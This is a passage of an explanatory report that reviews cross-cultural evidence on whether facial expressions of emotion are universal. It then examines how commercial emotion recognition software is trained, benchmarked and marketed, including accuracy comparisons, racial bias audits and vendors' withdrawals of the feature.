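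However, the most common answer may come from a minority of people. If 35% say "afraid" and the rest divide among "shocked", "worried" and "looking at something", "afraid" is still the most common answer. Barrett's review found that when people in cities choose their own words for faces, they give the expected word at moderate rates for posed faces and at low rates for spontaneous ones. The high averages come mostly from easier tests. In a meta-analysis the review describes, covering 87 experiments and more than 22,000 participants, 95% of the studies used posed faces and all but four had observers choose from a set of options. Even in these easier tests, observers agreed less about faces from other cultures than about faces from their own.

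Ekman and Keltner later made a different defence in reply to a newspaper article by Barrett. They cited a study in which people in rural India and the United States largely agreed when they described faces in their own words, and they accused Barrett of ignoring the difference between expressions that theorists had selected and expressions in general. Ekman's team had chosen its photographs because they fitted the theory, which is sensible for testing whether any universal expressions exist. But software that analyses interviews has to deal with faces that no theorist selected, so the defence supports the theory more than it supports the software.

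### The Himba, the Hadza and the Trobriand Islanders

For more than thirty years after Ekman's trips to New Guinea, claims about facial expressions among isolated peoples rested largely on three papers describing four groups. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, critics then began to question the narrow range of cultures psychologists had sampled, and two independent teams set out to retest the claims.

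A team led by Maria Gendron, and including Barrett, asked Himba herders in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles by emotion. The Himba distinguished pleasant from unpleasant expressions, but their piles gave only weak support for the six predicted emotions. They often described what a face was doing instead of what the person felt, and said that a wide-eyed, gasping face was "looking". In some societies, people commonly assume that they cannot know what is going on in another person's head, which anthropologists call "opacity of mind".

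That casts some doubt on the early evidence from the Fore. Richard Sorenson, Ekman's co-author in 1969, later wrote that when villagers said something like "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead. Ekman has dismissed this account, saying that Sorenson was a cinematographer without training in psychology and was present only in the first year, before the team introduced precautions against influencing people. Ekman's reply defends the later story experiment but somewhat weakens the case for the 1969 figures.

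Gendron's team next studied the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who still hunt and gather much of their food. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed that emotional expressions evolved among people who lived roughly this way, so the Hadza should be a favourable case for the theory. The researchers told them short stories about typical emotional events and asked them to choose the matching face. Participants did better than chance when the faces differed in valence, such as a smile and a scowl. Those who had been to school or spoke Swahili chose the expected faces more consistently. Of 27 participants with little outside contact, only 12 reliably picked the gasping face for the fear story.

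When the Hadza used their own words, 65% called the scowling face angry and 44% called the smiling face happy, both above chance. But they also often used "anger" for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces, so the word was a poor guide to which face they were looking at. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* concludes that the two studies gave little evidence of universal emotion perception.

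In *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017), the psychologist Carlos Crivelli and his colleagues showed five photographs to 32 teenagers aged 14 to 17 in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Ekman had taken the photographs among the Fore and published them as spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and disgust. The teenagers said in their own words how each person felt. The expected label appeared no more often than chance for any of the five faces, although the teenagers did agree with one another on other words.

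American and European observers usually see fear in a gasping face, but Trobrianders saw the face of someone about to attack. Crivelli and his colleagues found similar threatening faces in carvings and masks from several other societies, including the Maori. A security guard, or software that advises one, needs to know whether a wide-eyed man is frightened or about to hit someone.

These studies also have limits. The samples were small, some consisted entirely of teenagers, and asking someone to put a stranger's feelings into words is an odd request in a society where people seldom do so. Not all the recent results are negative. When Trobrianders chose from a set of options, they matched smiles with happiness and frowns with sadness at weak to moderate rates in all four studies in Barrett's review, though they were less consistent for fear, anger and disgust. Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins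 tested another small society in 2008 and found above-chance agreement for every emotion they reported, strong for happiness and weak for anger and fear. But the review found almost no specificity in any of these studies. In *Emotion recognition* (2017), Russell similarly concluded from work in New Guinea and Mozambique that most people there do not match faces and emotions in the predicted way.

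### Six million videos

Experiments with photographs cannot show when people actually make these faces. The largest attempt to find out is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), by Cowen, Keltner and researchers at Google. They used six million YouTube videos from 144 countries to test whether people around the world make the same kinds of expression in the same kinds of situation.

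The researchers first needed software that could label expressions. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, and picked the emotions they saw from a list of about 30 words. A neural network trained on their 273,599 ratings learned to predict the labels from facial movements. The researchers kept the 16 labels it predicted best, including amusement, anger, awe, concentration, doubt, pain and triumph.

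A separate network classified each video by subject. For three million of the videos, it used the images, title and description to assign them to 653 contexts, such as weddings, practical jokes and weightlifting. The researchers then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions. Faces labelled as showing amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, awe in videos of fireworks, and triumph in videos of sport.

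The context network in this design could use people's faces, so if it recognised parties partly by the guests' smiles, smiles and parties would go together automatically. To address this, the researchers identified the contexts of another three million videos from their titles and descriptions alone. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*.

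The best-known result is that the associations between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved across the 12 regions. Cowen and Prasad explained in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) that the researchers obtained this figure by comparing the whole pattern of associations in one region with the pattern in another. Neighbouring regions tended to be more alike. Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture?* reports that the Middle East and India shared 85% of the variation in their patterns, while each shared only 64% with the United States and 54% with Canada.

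The 70% figure describes how similar the associations between expressions and situations are across regions. It does not measure how often a situation produces an expression. Suppose, with invented figures, that triumphant faces appeared in 6% of sports videos and 2% of other videos in every region. The association would be perfectly preserved around the world, although 94% of sports videos contained no triumphant face. In the University of California's announcement, Anwar wrote that people from different cultures share about 70% of the expressions they use in response to different situations, which the study did not measure.

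The study also did not measure feelings, because the researchers had no way to ask the people in the videos. Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. Keltner made a bolder claim in the university's announcement, saying that the study supported Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal among humans.

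In a commentary published with the study in *Nature*, Barrett welcomed its scale and use of real situations but questioned the labels. The raters had used words such as "anger" rather than "scowl", so they were already inferring emotions, and the network learned to reproduce their inferences. The raters had also seen each face in its surroundings, and a stadium in the background may have helped make a face look triumphant. They all came from one country, which Barrett considered perhaps the most serious problem for a claim about universality.

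Some of this criticism is less serious than it first appears, because the finding does not depend on the raters having chosen the right word. If "triumph" were replaced with "pattern 14", the study would still have found that pattern 14 goes with sport in region after region. The influence of the background is harder to dismiss. Although the second experiment kept faces from affecting the context labels, context could still have affected the raters' labels for faces. If the network picked up cues other than facial movement, such as lighting or headgear, some of the associations could be artificial.

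In their defence, Cowen and Prasad reported that the network performed consistently across demographic groups on a separate set of 1,500 images. Cowen acknowledged that every culture in the study had internet access, so expressions might have spread through globalisation. But he found no sign that Western European habits had dominated, since the regions closest to the world average were Indonesia and the Philippines.

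### What people in different countries expect a face to mean

Cowen and Keltner also worked on a later study that addressed several of Barrett's objections. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) write that earlier algorithms had learned from one culture's ratings and captured less than half of the variation in expression even within that culture. Their own study covered China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela.

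The 5,833 participants each saw some of 4,659 photographs, copied the expressions in front of a webcam, and rated what the person in each picture seemed to feel, using 48 words for emotions and mental states. The copying produced 423,193 new photographs and separated the expressions from their original surroundings. A muddy footballer's grimace, for example, now appeared without the mud or jersey on the faces of many people of different ages, sexes and ethnicities sitting at computers. A network trained on the copies therefore had to predict the ratings from facial movement. It learned each country's ratings separately, with no information about which Chinese or Amharic word corresponded to which English one.

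The network identified 28 kinds of expression with a distinct meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them had much the same meaning in all six. Overall, the meanings were 63% preserved across countries. The other 37% reflects a mix of real cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, which the researchers could not separate. Some of the differences would matter to a user. For example, people in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, while people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving.

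This is better evidence of shared meanings than the YouTube study provides, and it covers far more than six emotions. The participants still chose from a list, though a long one. They all had a computer and a webcam, so the study provides little evidence about people like the Hadza. Brooks and colleagues also state that they studied what faces convey to observers, not what the people in the pictures felt. The lead author and several coauthors work for Hume AI.

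In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (2024), Chen, Messinger and colleagues at the University of Glasgow used a computer to generate random combinations of 41 facial movements on realistic moving faces, rather than choosing photographs. Sixty East Asian and 60 Western European observers each judged 2,400 of these animations, choosing one of six emotions and an intensity, or "other" if nothing fitted. The researchers then worked out which movements had led each observer to say "angry" or "very angry". This let them model the expression each observer expects without assuming in advance what an angry face looks like.

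The two groups' expectations only partly overlapped. When the researchers used one culture's models to classify the other's, they could identify happiness, surprise and sadness accurately, but not how intense those emotions were. For anger, the two cultures' models shared the movements that make an expression intense but differed in the ones that make it angry. An East Asian and a European might therefore both see that a colleague is very worked up but disagree about whether he is angry. Classification was less accurate overall for disgust and fear.

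Earlier work by the same laboratory compared a much larger vocabulary of emotion words in Britain and China. It found 62 different expected expressions, several of them for the same emotion, and these reduced to four broad patterns common to both cultures. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a 2026 review, cites this work to argue against six universal expressions. It adds that East Asian observers often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Western observers do. The standard faces may also vary by country. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* compared a Swedish and a Japanese collection of photographs, and found that networks trained on one were less accurate when tested on the other and confused particular pairs of emotions.

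### The same face in a different situation

Nearly all the studies so far showed observers a face with little or nothing around it. In daily life people also know where someone is and what has just happened. Russell describes a photograph in which the basketball player LeBron James looks astonished, with raised brows and an open mouth. The uncropped version shows him looking up at the hoop, and few people would think the hoop had surprised him. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a person with a furrowed brow, narrowed eyes and a downturned mouth who has forgotten their reading glasses and is struggling to read a menu.

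Experiments confirm that the situation can matter more than the face when people judge emotions. When Carroll and Russell described someone in a situation that would make most people angry and showed participants the standard fearful face, participants judged the person to be angry. Russell had expected observers to still rely on the face to tell whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, but admits that later experiments proved him wrong. The situation also affects how people respond to a smile. In a game where players could cooperate or compete, participants cooperated less with a virtual character that smiled after a competitive move than with one that played identically but smiled after cooperating.

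However, observers do not always rely on context. In an experiment described in Barrett's review, researchers put faces on bodies that suggested a different emotion, such as a scowling face on a body holding a dirty nappy. Children looked back and forth between the two, and the youngest were as likely to go by the context as by the face. Adults looked at the face and ignored the body when judging it. Most such experiments also deliberately pair faces with contexts that conflict with them. At a funeral, for example, the face and the occasion usually agree, so it may rarely matter which of them an observer relies on.

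Ekman accepted part of this argument in 1993, when he wrote that studies of faces without context show what a face can signal, "not what information it typically does signal", and that researchers knew virtually nothing about the latter. He thought that someone who saw an angry villager might think that somebody had insulted her or that she was about to hit someone, rather than think of the word "angry". The Trobrianders who took a gasping face as a sign of a coming attack were interpreting it in this way, though Ekman's theory did not predict their conclusion.

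### How much is universal

In 1995 Russell wrote that he and his opponents could agree that "the amount of universality is greater than 0% and less than 100%". Ekman disliked expressing universality as a percentage. He thought that certain facial configurations are universally connected to certain emotions, while cultures differ in their emotion words, their display rules and the events that trigger emotions.

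Russell's own proposal, minimal universality, is that people everywhere can tell roughly how pleasant and how activated someone feels, and infer the specific emotion from context and their culture's categories. The Fore story experiment is difficult to explain this way. In one version, 31 adults heard the anger story and chose among an angry, a fearful and a sad face. All three look unpleasant, so people who perceived only pleasantness would have been right a third of the time. If they also perceived activation, they could have ruled out the sad face and been right about half the time. But 87% chose the angry face. Unless the procedure gave the answer away, they saw something more specific in the face than displeasure and activation.

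Defenders of universality can also claim that people in many countries attach similar meanings to probably more than six expressions, and that similar expressions occur in similar situations across much of the world. Their case is strongest for smiles and happiness, and much weaker for fearful faces, which the Fore did not distinguish from surprised ones and the Trobrianders saw as threatening.

The critics can point out that observers agree less about which emotion a face shows when they use their own words, and that agreement has been weakest in some of the societies with the least outside contact. They also have the stronger argument on specificity, since people in many places use one emotion word for several different faces. Researchers have not settled how much of the agreement comes from evolution and how much from a century of shared films and photographs, and they have fewer isolated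 societies left in which to study the question.

A company that sells emotion recognition software has to account for the 37% of facial expressions' meaning that Brooks and colleagues could not show to be shared across cultures. It can mostly ignore whether people inherited their expressions or learned them, for example from television, because learned expressions are no harder to interpret than inherited ones.

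## How facial emotion recognition software works and how accurate it is

Facial emotion recognition software takes a photograph or video of a face and returns a score for each word on a list of emotions. According to *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020), such programs generally find and track the face, then locate points on it and measure how those points move, and finally match the pattern to a label. The last step draws on psychological theory, as most programs choose among the six emotions Ekman studied.

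### From pixels to a label

In a video interview, the program draws a box around the applicant's face and usually discards the rest of the picture. It then marks landmarks, such as the corners of her mouth and the inner ends of her brows. If the gap between her brows and eyes shrinks from one frame to the next, the program can record action unit 4, a lowered brow. Up to this point it is measuring movement, and someone trained in the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) could check its work.

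Older programs classified such measurements, or other features that engineers designed by hand. Affdex, from the MIT spin-off Affectiva, summarised the directions of edges in the image and passed this summary to a fairly simple classifier. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural networks have since replaced most hand-designed features. A network takes in the pixels of the face and learns from labelled examples which patterns predict each label. This has raised accuracy but made the results harder to check. The network may rely on lowered brows, or on anything else that correlates with the label in its training images, such as lighting or skin colour.

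In many systems, the classifier first produces a raw score z for each label and then converts the scores into percentages:

P(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a program has only the labels "angry", "sad" and "neutral", and gives the applicant raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%. The percentages have to add up to 100, so a program with no label for concentration, when given a concentrating face, still divides the full 100% among the labels it has.

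Facet, a product that researchers used widely until Apple bought the company behind it, scored each emotion separately. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, give the formula that converts its "evidence" score e into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−e))

Facet's scores described how an observer would judge a face. A score of 0 meant a 50% probability that an expert human coder would recognise the expression, and a score of 1 meant a probability of about 91%.

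With video, the program scores every frame, and somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. Dupré and colleagues converted the probabilities into odds and added them up for each emotion over the whole clip. Under that rule, one frame at 99% (odds of 99 to 1) counts as much as 99 frames at 50%. Averaging the probabilities instead could give the same clip a different label. A recruiter who sees only the final label can't tell which rule produced it.

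*The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an art installation that makes the labelling step unusually easy to see. The screen asks viewers to smile, and the software compares the curve of the mouth with a threshold that the artist set by hand. The screen also shows a percentage next to the word "Happy", but this number is an object detector's confidence that a person is present. Shen staged the captions, so the work is not evidence about commercial products, but it shows how easily a caption can make a measurement of one thing look like a measurement of another.

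### What annotators' labels teach the software

AffectNet and RAF-DB, two of the most popular image collections for training these systems, consist of photographs from the internet. Annotators chose an emotion label for each face by looking at it, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt.

Georgiou and colleagues define facial expression recognition as recognising what a face displays, and note that annotators for the major datasets label displayed behaviour. They use "facial affect recognition" for attempts to infer a state that nobody can observe directly, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. Vendors have not always made this distinction. For example, Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's claim that its old Emotion API could detect what a person in a video was feeling.

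The mathematics of training explains why the distinction matters. The usual penalty for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's label, and training adjusts the network to make the total penalty as small as possible. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a certain kind of face angry and 30% would call it something else. If q is the probability the network gives to "angry", the average penalty is:

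−0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q = 0.7, so a well-trained network gives the face a 70% probability of anger because 70% of annotators would say "angry". The network estimates P(labelled angry | image), but the recruiter wants to know P(felt anger | image).

Nothing in the training data connects the observers' labels to what people actually feel. Suppose observers label 100 applicants angry, but only 30 of them are. A program that matched the observers every time would score 100% on a benchmark made from their labels and still be wrong about the feelings of 70 applicants. More photographs and larger networks would bring the program's answers closer to the observers' labels, but would not correct those 70 errors.

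Developers could train on self-reports instead, as Cowen and colleagues did, but volunteers would have to describe their feelings after each recording. Photographs from the internet are much cheaper, and hundreds of thousands are available.

For some purposes, the user only needs to know how an observer would label a face. Even then, several common benchmarking practices overstate how well the software would agree with observers in actual use.

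### Posed faces and borrowed test questions

Someone who poses anger for a photographer wants viewers to recognize it, so the pose is easier to label than the face of someone who is angry in a meeting. Tests made up of posed faces therefore overstate the software's accuracy. Researchers started using internet photographs partly to avoid this problem, and they call such collections "in the wild".

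In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), Khan and Stinson examined random samples of 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet images and 35.3% of the RAF-DB images to be posed. Many of these images came from web searches for emotion words, which probably explains much of the result, since a search for "angry man" is likely to return stock photographs and film stills.

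No established method exists for telling posed from spontaneous faces in a still image, so Khan and Stinson devised their own rules. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised. For other expressions, they looked for recognisable actors, plain single-colour backgrounds, and people who stared straight at the camera under strong artificial light. The rule about actors is more convincing than the rule about smiles, because an actor in a film scene is performing, whereas a happy person may smile without raised cheeks and many people can raise their cheeks on request. The researchers also drew equal numbers of images for each emotion label, although happy faces dominate the full collections. I think the audit is good evidence that posed images are common in these datasets, but its exact percentages should be treated as rough.

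The short list of labels also raises accuracy scores. With seven options, a program that guesses at random is right about 14% of the time, and it never has to distinguish anger from determination or puzzlement. Annotators face the kind of forced choice that Russell criticised, and must pick one main emotion even if a face seems to show a mixture. RAF-DB has one version with only the most popular label for each image and another that combines the top two. In tests on the single-label version, a program is marked wrong if it picks the annotators' second most popular label.

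The largest distortion probably comes from testing a program on images from the same source as its training data. It is a bit like setting an exam with questions from the textbook's own exercises. In January 2026, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, reported what happens when the source changes. They took three research models that had each claimed the best results of their time, and trained each on AffectNet, RAF-DB and a third collection called ExpW. They then tested every trained version on all three. These are the accuracy figures, in percent, for the strongest model, POSTER++:

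| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67 | 75 | 54 |
| RAF-DB | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| ExpW | 42 | 77 | 73 |

The version trained on RAF-DB scored 92% on images from that collection, and a developer could truthfully advertise that figure. It scored 49% on AffectNet, which uses the same seven labels but has different photographs and annotators. Another model, DAN, fell from 76% on RAF-DB to 37% on ExpW. Across all three models, accuracy averaged about 71% when the training and test images came from the same collection and about 53% when they did not.

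Accuracy does not always fall when a model is tested on a different collection of images. Versions of POSTER++ trained on AffectNet or ExpW did better on RAF-DB than on their own test images, so RAF-DB seems to be an easier test. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion differs between collections because each team of annotators followed its own conventions. This fits with how the networks are trained. A network learns to predict the labels one group of observers would give, so it has to be tested again before anyone relies on it to predict another group's.

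These models are research systems, and a commercial developer may well train on more varied data. But all three collections consist of web photographs, so moving from one to another is a fairly small change. An image of a badly lit applicant looking at notes beside her screen differs more from the photographs in RAF-DB than those in AffectNet do.

Accuracy can also hide failures on the less common emotions. If 700 of 1,000 test images show happy faces, a program that labels everything happy is 70% accurate and never finds a single angry face. Many researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of "angry" labels that match the annotators' labels, with recall, the share of faces labelled angry by annotators that the program finds:

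F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging the F1 scores of all emotions gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. The program that labels every face "happy" would get an average of 0.12. POSTER++, trained and tested on ExpW, had an accuracy of 73% but an average F1 of 0.50. When the researchers tested this ExpW-trained version on AffectNet, it did worst on anger, disgust and fear, which are the rarest labels in ExpW and probably the ones a security company or an employer would care about most.

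### Commercial products against human observers

The broadest independent comparisons of commercial products date from 2020, so they do not establish how well current versions work. Similar public tests of products on sale in 2026 are hard to find, and one vendor still uses a 2020 comparison in its marketing.

Dupré and colleagues tested eight products on 937 short videos. In 467 of the videos, people followed a psychologist's instruction to portray one of the six emotions, and the products were scored against the intended emotion. The other 470 showed students reacting to scenes from films and television. The creators of that collection had picked out the expressive moments and labelled them by their own judgement, and the products were scored against those labels. Neither set of labels was based on what the people in the videos said they felt.

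Fourteen people also watched all the videos and labeled each one with one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion". The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the reference.

| Observer or product | Match (%) |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 72 |
| Facet (Emotient) | 62 |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57 |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 57 |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55 |
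| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 53 |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50 |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 49 |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48 |

All eight products beat random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six emotions. The two best came close to the human observers on posed faces. Most did worse on spontaneous expressions, and their mistakes on those were also less like the ones people made.

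The spontaneous videos included 196 happy clips and only three angry ones, so a program that called every face happy would have matched the labels on 42% of the clips, and the comparison could show almost nothing about spontaneous anger. The human observers' advantage over the software is also hard to interpret. The labels for these clips came from other people's opinions, which favored human observers. But the observers were at a disadvantage in another way, because they could choose "no/other emotion" and be marked wrong, while the researchers always took the product's highest-scoring emotion as its answer.

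Krumhuber and colleagues tested a single product, Facet, on far more material. They used 14 video collections, nine of posed expressions and five of spontaneous ones, and again relied on the labels assigned by the collections' creators. Facet matched those labels for 70% of the posed videos and 45% of the spontaneous ones. Its match rate for individual collections ranged from 97% on two posed sets to 26% on DynEmo, a spontaneous set whose clips average more than a minute and a half.

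The same version of an emotion recognition product could score about 50% on one test and 95% on another, so anyone who cites either figure needs to name the test.

Part of the difference was technical, since people who react spontaneously move and tilt their heads more, and Facet did worse with tilted heads. But the posed faces also matched the patterns that basic emotion theory prescribes more closely, and how closely a face matched explained about a quarter of the variation in whether Facet labelled it correctly. In some of the collections, the makers had told people which facial muscles to move. A program that has learned the theory's version of a scowl and recognises it in someone who was told to scowl has measured movement well, but it has not been tested on an angry person.

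Dupré and colleagues describe an experiment in which the accuracy of CERT, a forerunner of Facet, also dropped from 89% for intense, stereotyped expressions to 21% for subtle ones. Human observers' accuracy dropped only from 88% to 79%. An applicant annoyed by a question will probably try to look composed, so an interview is likely to produce more subtle expressions than stereotyped ones.

Facet did best on a smaller sample of 162 clips from the same 14 collections. It matched the labels about 65% of the time, as did 124 human judges, and the software and the people tended to confuse the same emotions. Krumhuber and colleagues considered this evidence that automated analysis is a suitable tool for assessing facial expressions. That conclusion is reasonable for expressions, and a company could reasonably use it to sell the software as a replacement for human labellers.

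### Black and white faces with the same smile

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared how two commercial services scored the emotions of Black and white basketball players. It used 400 official NBA portraits from the 2016–17 season because the players are similar in age, sex, clothing and fitness, and all look at the camera. The study had no self-reports, posing instructions or observers' labels to establish the correct emotion, and tested only whether the services gave the same emotion scores to Black and white players who smiled equally.

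In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that the service Face++ rated Black basketball players twice as angry as white ones on average, and that the difference remained when she compared players with similar smiles. For example, Face++ measured the smiles of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, at 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. It scored Collison as 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

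Microsoft's service instead rated Black players about three times as contemptuous as white players on average, but mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black applicant would therefore have to smile more broadly than a white one to get the same score. Without a reference, Rhue could not rule out that the players' faces differed in some way other than their smiles, but a difference in brows or eyelids seems unlikely to explain why a smiling man in a team portrait was scored as 27% angry. Both services have changed since 2018, and Microsoft's no longer offers emotion scores to general customers.

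In their 2025 audit, Khan and Stinson looked for the same problem in two research models, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet. They ran both on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs in which annotators had recorded each person's apparent race. They then sampled 2,650 of the models' predictions and noted whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face. They therefore judged the models against their own observations of facial movement, which avoids any claim about feelings.

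The researchers saw smiles or neutral expressions on many of the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Among people who appeared white, 23.4% were smiling and 32.7% had neutral faces, a total of 56%. The figures were 33% and 51.2% for people who appeared Black (84% in total), and 35.2% and 53.9% for people who appeared Indian (89% in total). The models had scored 66% and 89% on their own benchmarks.

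The racial comparison is less certain than it appears because the audit measured how many negatively labelled people were smiling, not how many smiling people were labelled negatively. If the Black people in FairFace smiled more often than the white people, more of them would appear among the errors even if the model treated every smile alike. The differences in smiling were also not statistically significant for people who appeared Latino or Middle Eastern, though the differences in neutral faces were significant for every group. The high overall rate of wrong negative labels does not depend on comparing racial groups.

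Khan and Stinson found that only 4% of their sampled training images showed people with the darkest skin tones. More varied photographs might help, but the annotators could also introduce bias. The audit cites research in which people judge the expressions of other racial groups more negatively and observers are more likely to see anger in Black schoolchildren than in white ones. A network trained on such judgements would reproduce them, and if the test labels came from similar annotators, the benchmark would count the biased answers as correct.

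### What Microsoft, HireVue and Amazon changed

In 2018 Microsoft advertised facial expressions of emotion as universal, but in June 2022 it announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, cited privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people.

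Microsoft made an exception for accessibility, so that Seeing AI, its app for blind and partially sighted people, could go on describing faces. A blind user who asks whether a friend is smiling wants to know what a sighted observer would see, and a network trained on observers' labels can reasonably estimate that. Microsoft's withdrawal covered only faces. According to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, its Azure platform offers sentiment analysis of workplace messages.

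HireVue, which sells video interviews to large employers, used to assess applicants partly by their facial movements. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. It said its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that their faces added very little to its predictions. HireVue was under public pressure when it gave this explanation, but it had data on how the people it assessed later performed at work, which few academic researchers have. It also had a commercial reason to keep a feature that worked.

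Amazon has kept emotion labels in its Rekognition service, which returns terms such as "happy", "angry" and "calm" with a confidence score. Its documentation warns developers that these labels describe only the appearance of the face, not the person's inner emotional state, since someone who makes a sad face may not be sad. This warning is accurate and more candid than most marketing in the industry. But it is addressed to developers, and the recruiter or manager who uses their software sees the word "angry" on a screen without it.

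### What employers can buy in 2026

Smaller companies have kept selling emotion recognition software. Ellen Cushing's Atlantic article *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, as summarised by The Decoder, describes a growing market for software that rates the emotions of workers and job applicants. One company, Imentiv, markets emotional analysis for hiring. Cushing ran another product, MorphCast, during a video meeting with her boss, and it labelled her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". These labels go beyond the six basic emotions, but many products in this market still build on Ekman's theory, according to The Atlantic.

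MorphCast came seventh of eight in the test by Dupré and colleagues, with 49% accuracy. Its founder and chief executive, Stefano Bargagni, nevertheless writes in *How Accurate Is Emotion AI?* that the study "can be considered a certification of MorphCast accuracy" and that the product showed high reliability. Another page on the company's website, *How Accurate is Facial Emotion Recognition (FER)?*, gives accuracy as around 75% to 80% for the best software and around 90% for people. In the study that both pages rely on, the best software reached 62% and people 72%.

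Some of Bargagni's points are fair. MorphCast's model is smaller than a megabyte and runs in the user's browser, so the video of a face need not leave the computer. None of the other products in the comparison worked that way. The version that Dupré and colleagues tested is also more than six years old, and the current one may be much better. A new independent test would show whether it is, and the company could commission one.

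Europe banned most emotion recognition at work, and MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area. The Decoder cites an estimate that the world market for emotion recognition will triple to $9 billion by 2030. Such forecasts deserve little trust. In 2020, Dupré and colleagues quoted a forecast that the market for affective computing, a somewhat broader category, would reach $90 billion by 2024.

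Larger companies have at least considered returning to workplace mood monitoring. Based on patent records, The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among those interested in data on how people feel at work, though it notes that most patents never become products. It also points out that the best office work tends to come from focus and thought, which seldom make people smile. Software that counts smiles would therefore tend to score employees lower when they are doing their best work.

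Workers would also adapt to the software. Cushing worries more about software that works than software that fails, because employees would then have the extra job of convincing "the emotion robot" that they were cheerful enough. That might be quite easy, since these programs have always done best with posed faces. If employees smiled for the camera, the software could agree with observers more often while its labels became a less reliable guide to how employees felt.

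### Where the software is good enough

The case for these products is strongest when they claim to estimate how a person comes across to others, rather than what she feels. Someone rehearsing for an interview, for example, wants to know how she will come across, and the software can estimate this if the people who labelled its training data resemble her interviewers. Khan and Stinson would like developers to present the technology in this way, as a tool for detecting cues that people express on purpose. They think it suits communication much better than security.

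Software is also faster and more consistent than human FACS coders, since it can process thousands of clips overnight and apply the same rule to each. For a researcher who wants to count raised cheeks in 3,812 videos, an imperfect program may be the only affordable option. She can have a human coder check a sample, then exclude from her analysis any movements the program measures badly.

Some uses do not require an emotion label. According to InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), trucks carry cameras with software that checks the driver's face for signs of fatigue and lost concentration. The software comes from Visage Technologies, one of the eight companies in the 2020 test. Long eye closures are visible, and they are dangerous whatever the driver feels. The developer can check the alarms against lane departures and near misses rather than against anyone's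 opinion of a face. The system can still raise false alarms, and drivers may reasonably object to the camera.

Averaging reactions across an audience removes only the errors that differ from viewer to viewer. This weakens the most common commercial argument for the software, which is that a company testing an advertisement needs only the average reaction. If a program wrongly labels Black viewers' ambiguous expressions as contempt, their average will contain the full error, however many of them are tested.

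An advertiser can avoid some of these errors by comparing two advertisements shown to the same people. An error that adds the same amount of contempt to both scores cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the error depends on how broadly people smile, as it did with Microsoft's service in 2018, it will not cancel out completely, because it will be smaller for the funnier advertisement. Comparing two audiences is even riskier, so a company that wants to know whether Black viewers liked an advertisement less than white viewers would do better to ask them.

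## Emotion inference from voice, body signals, text and general-purpose AI models

Emotion recognition software can use signals other than the face. A recorded job interview also contains the applicant's voice and words, a smartwatch could add her heart rate, and a general-purpose AI model could read the conversation along with her application. Some of these signals carry information that a face lacks. For example, the applicant may say what she is upset about. But developers still need labelled examples, and most of the labels for voice and text, like those for faces, come from observers.

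### Actors' voices and podcast voices

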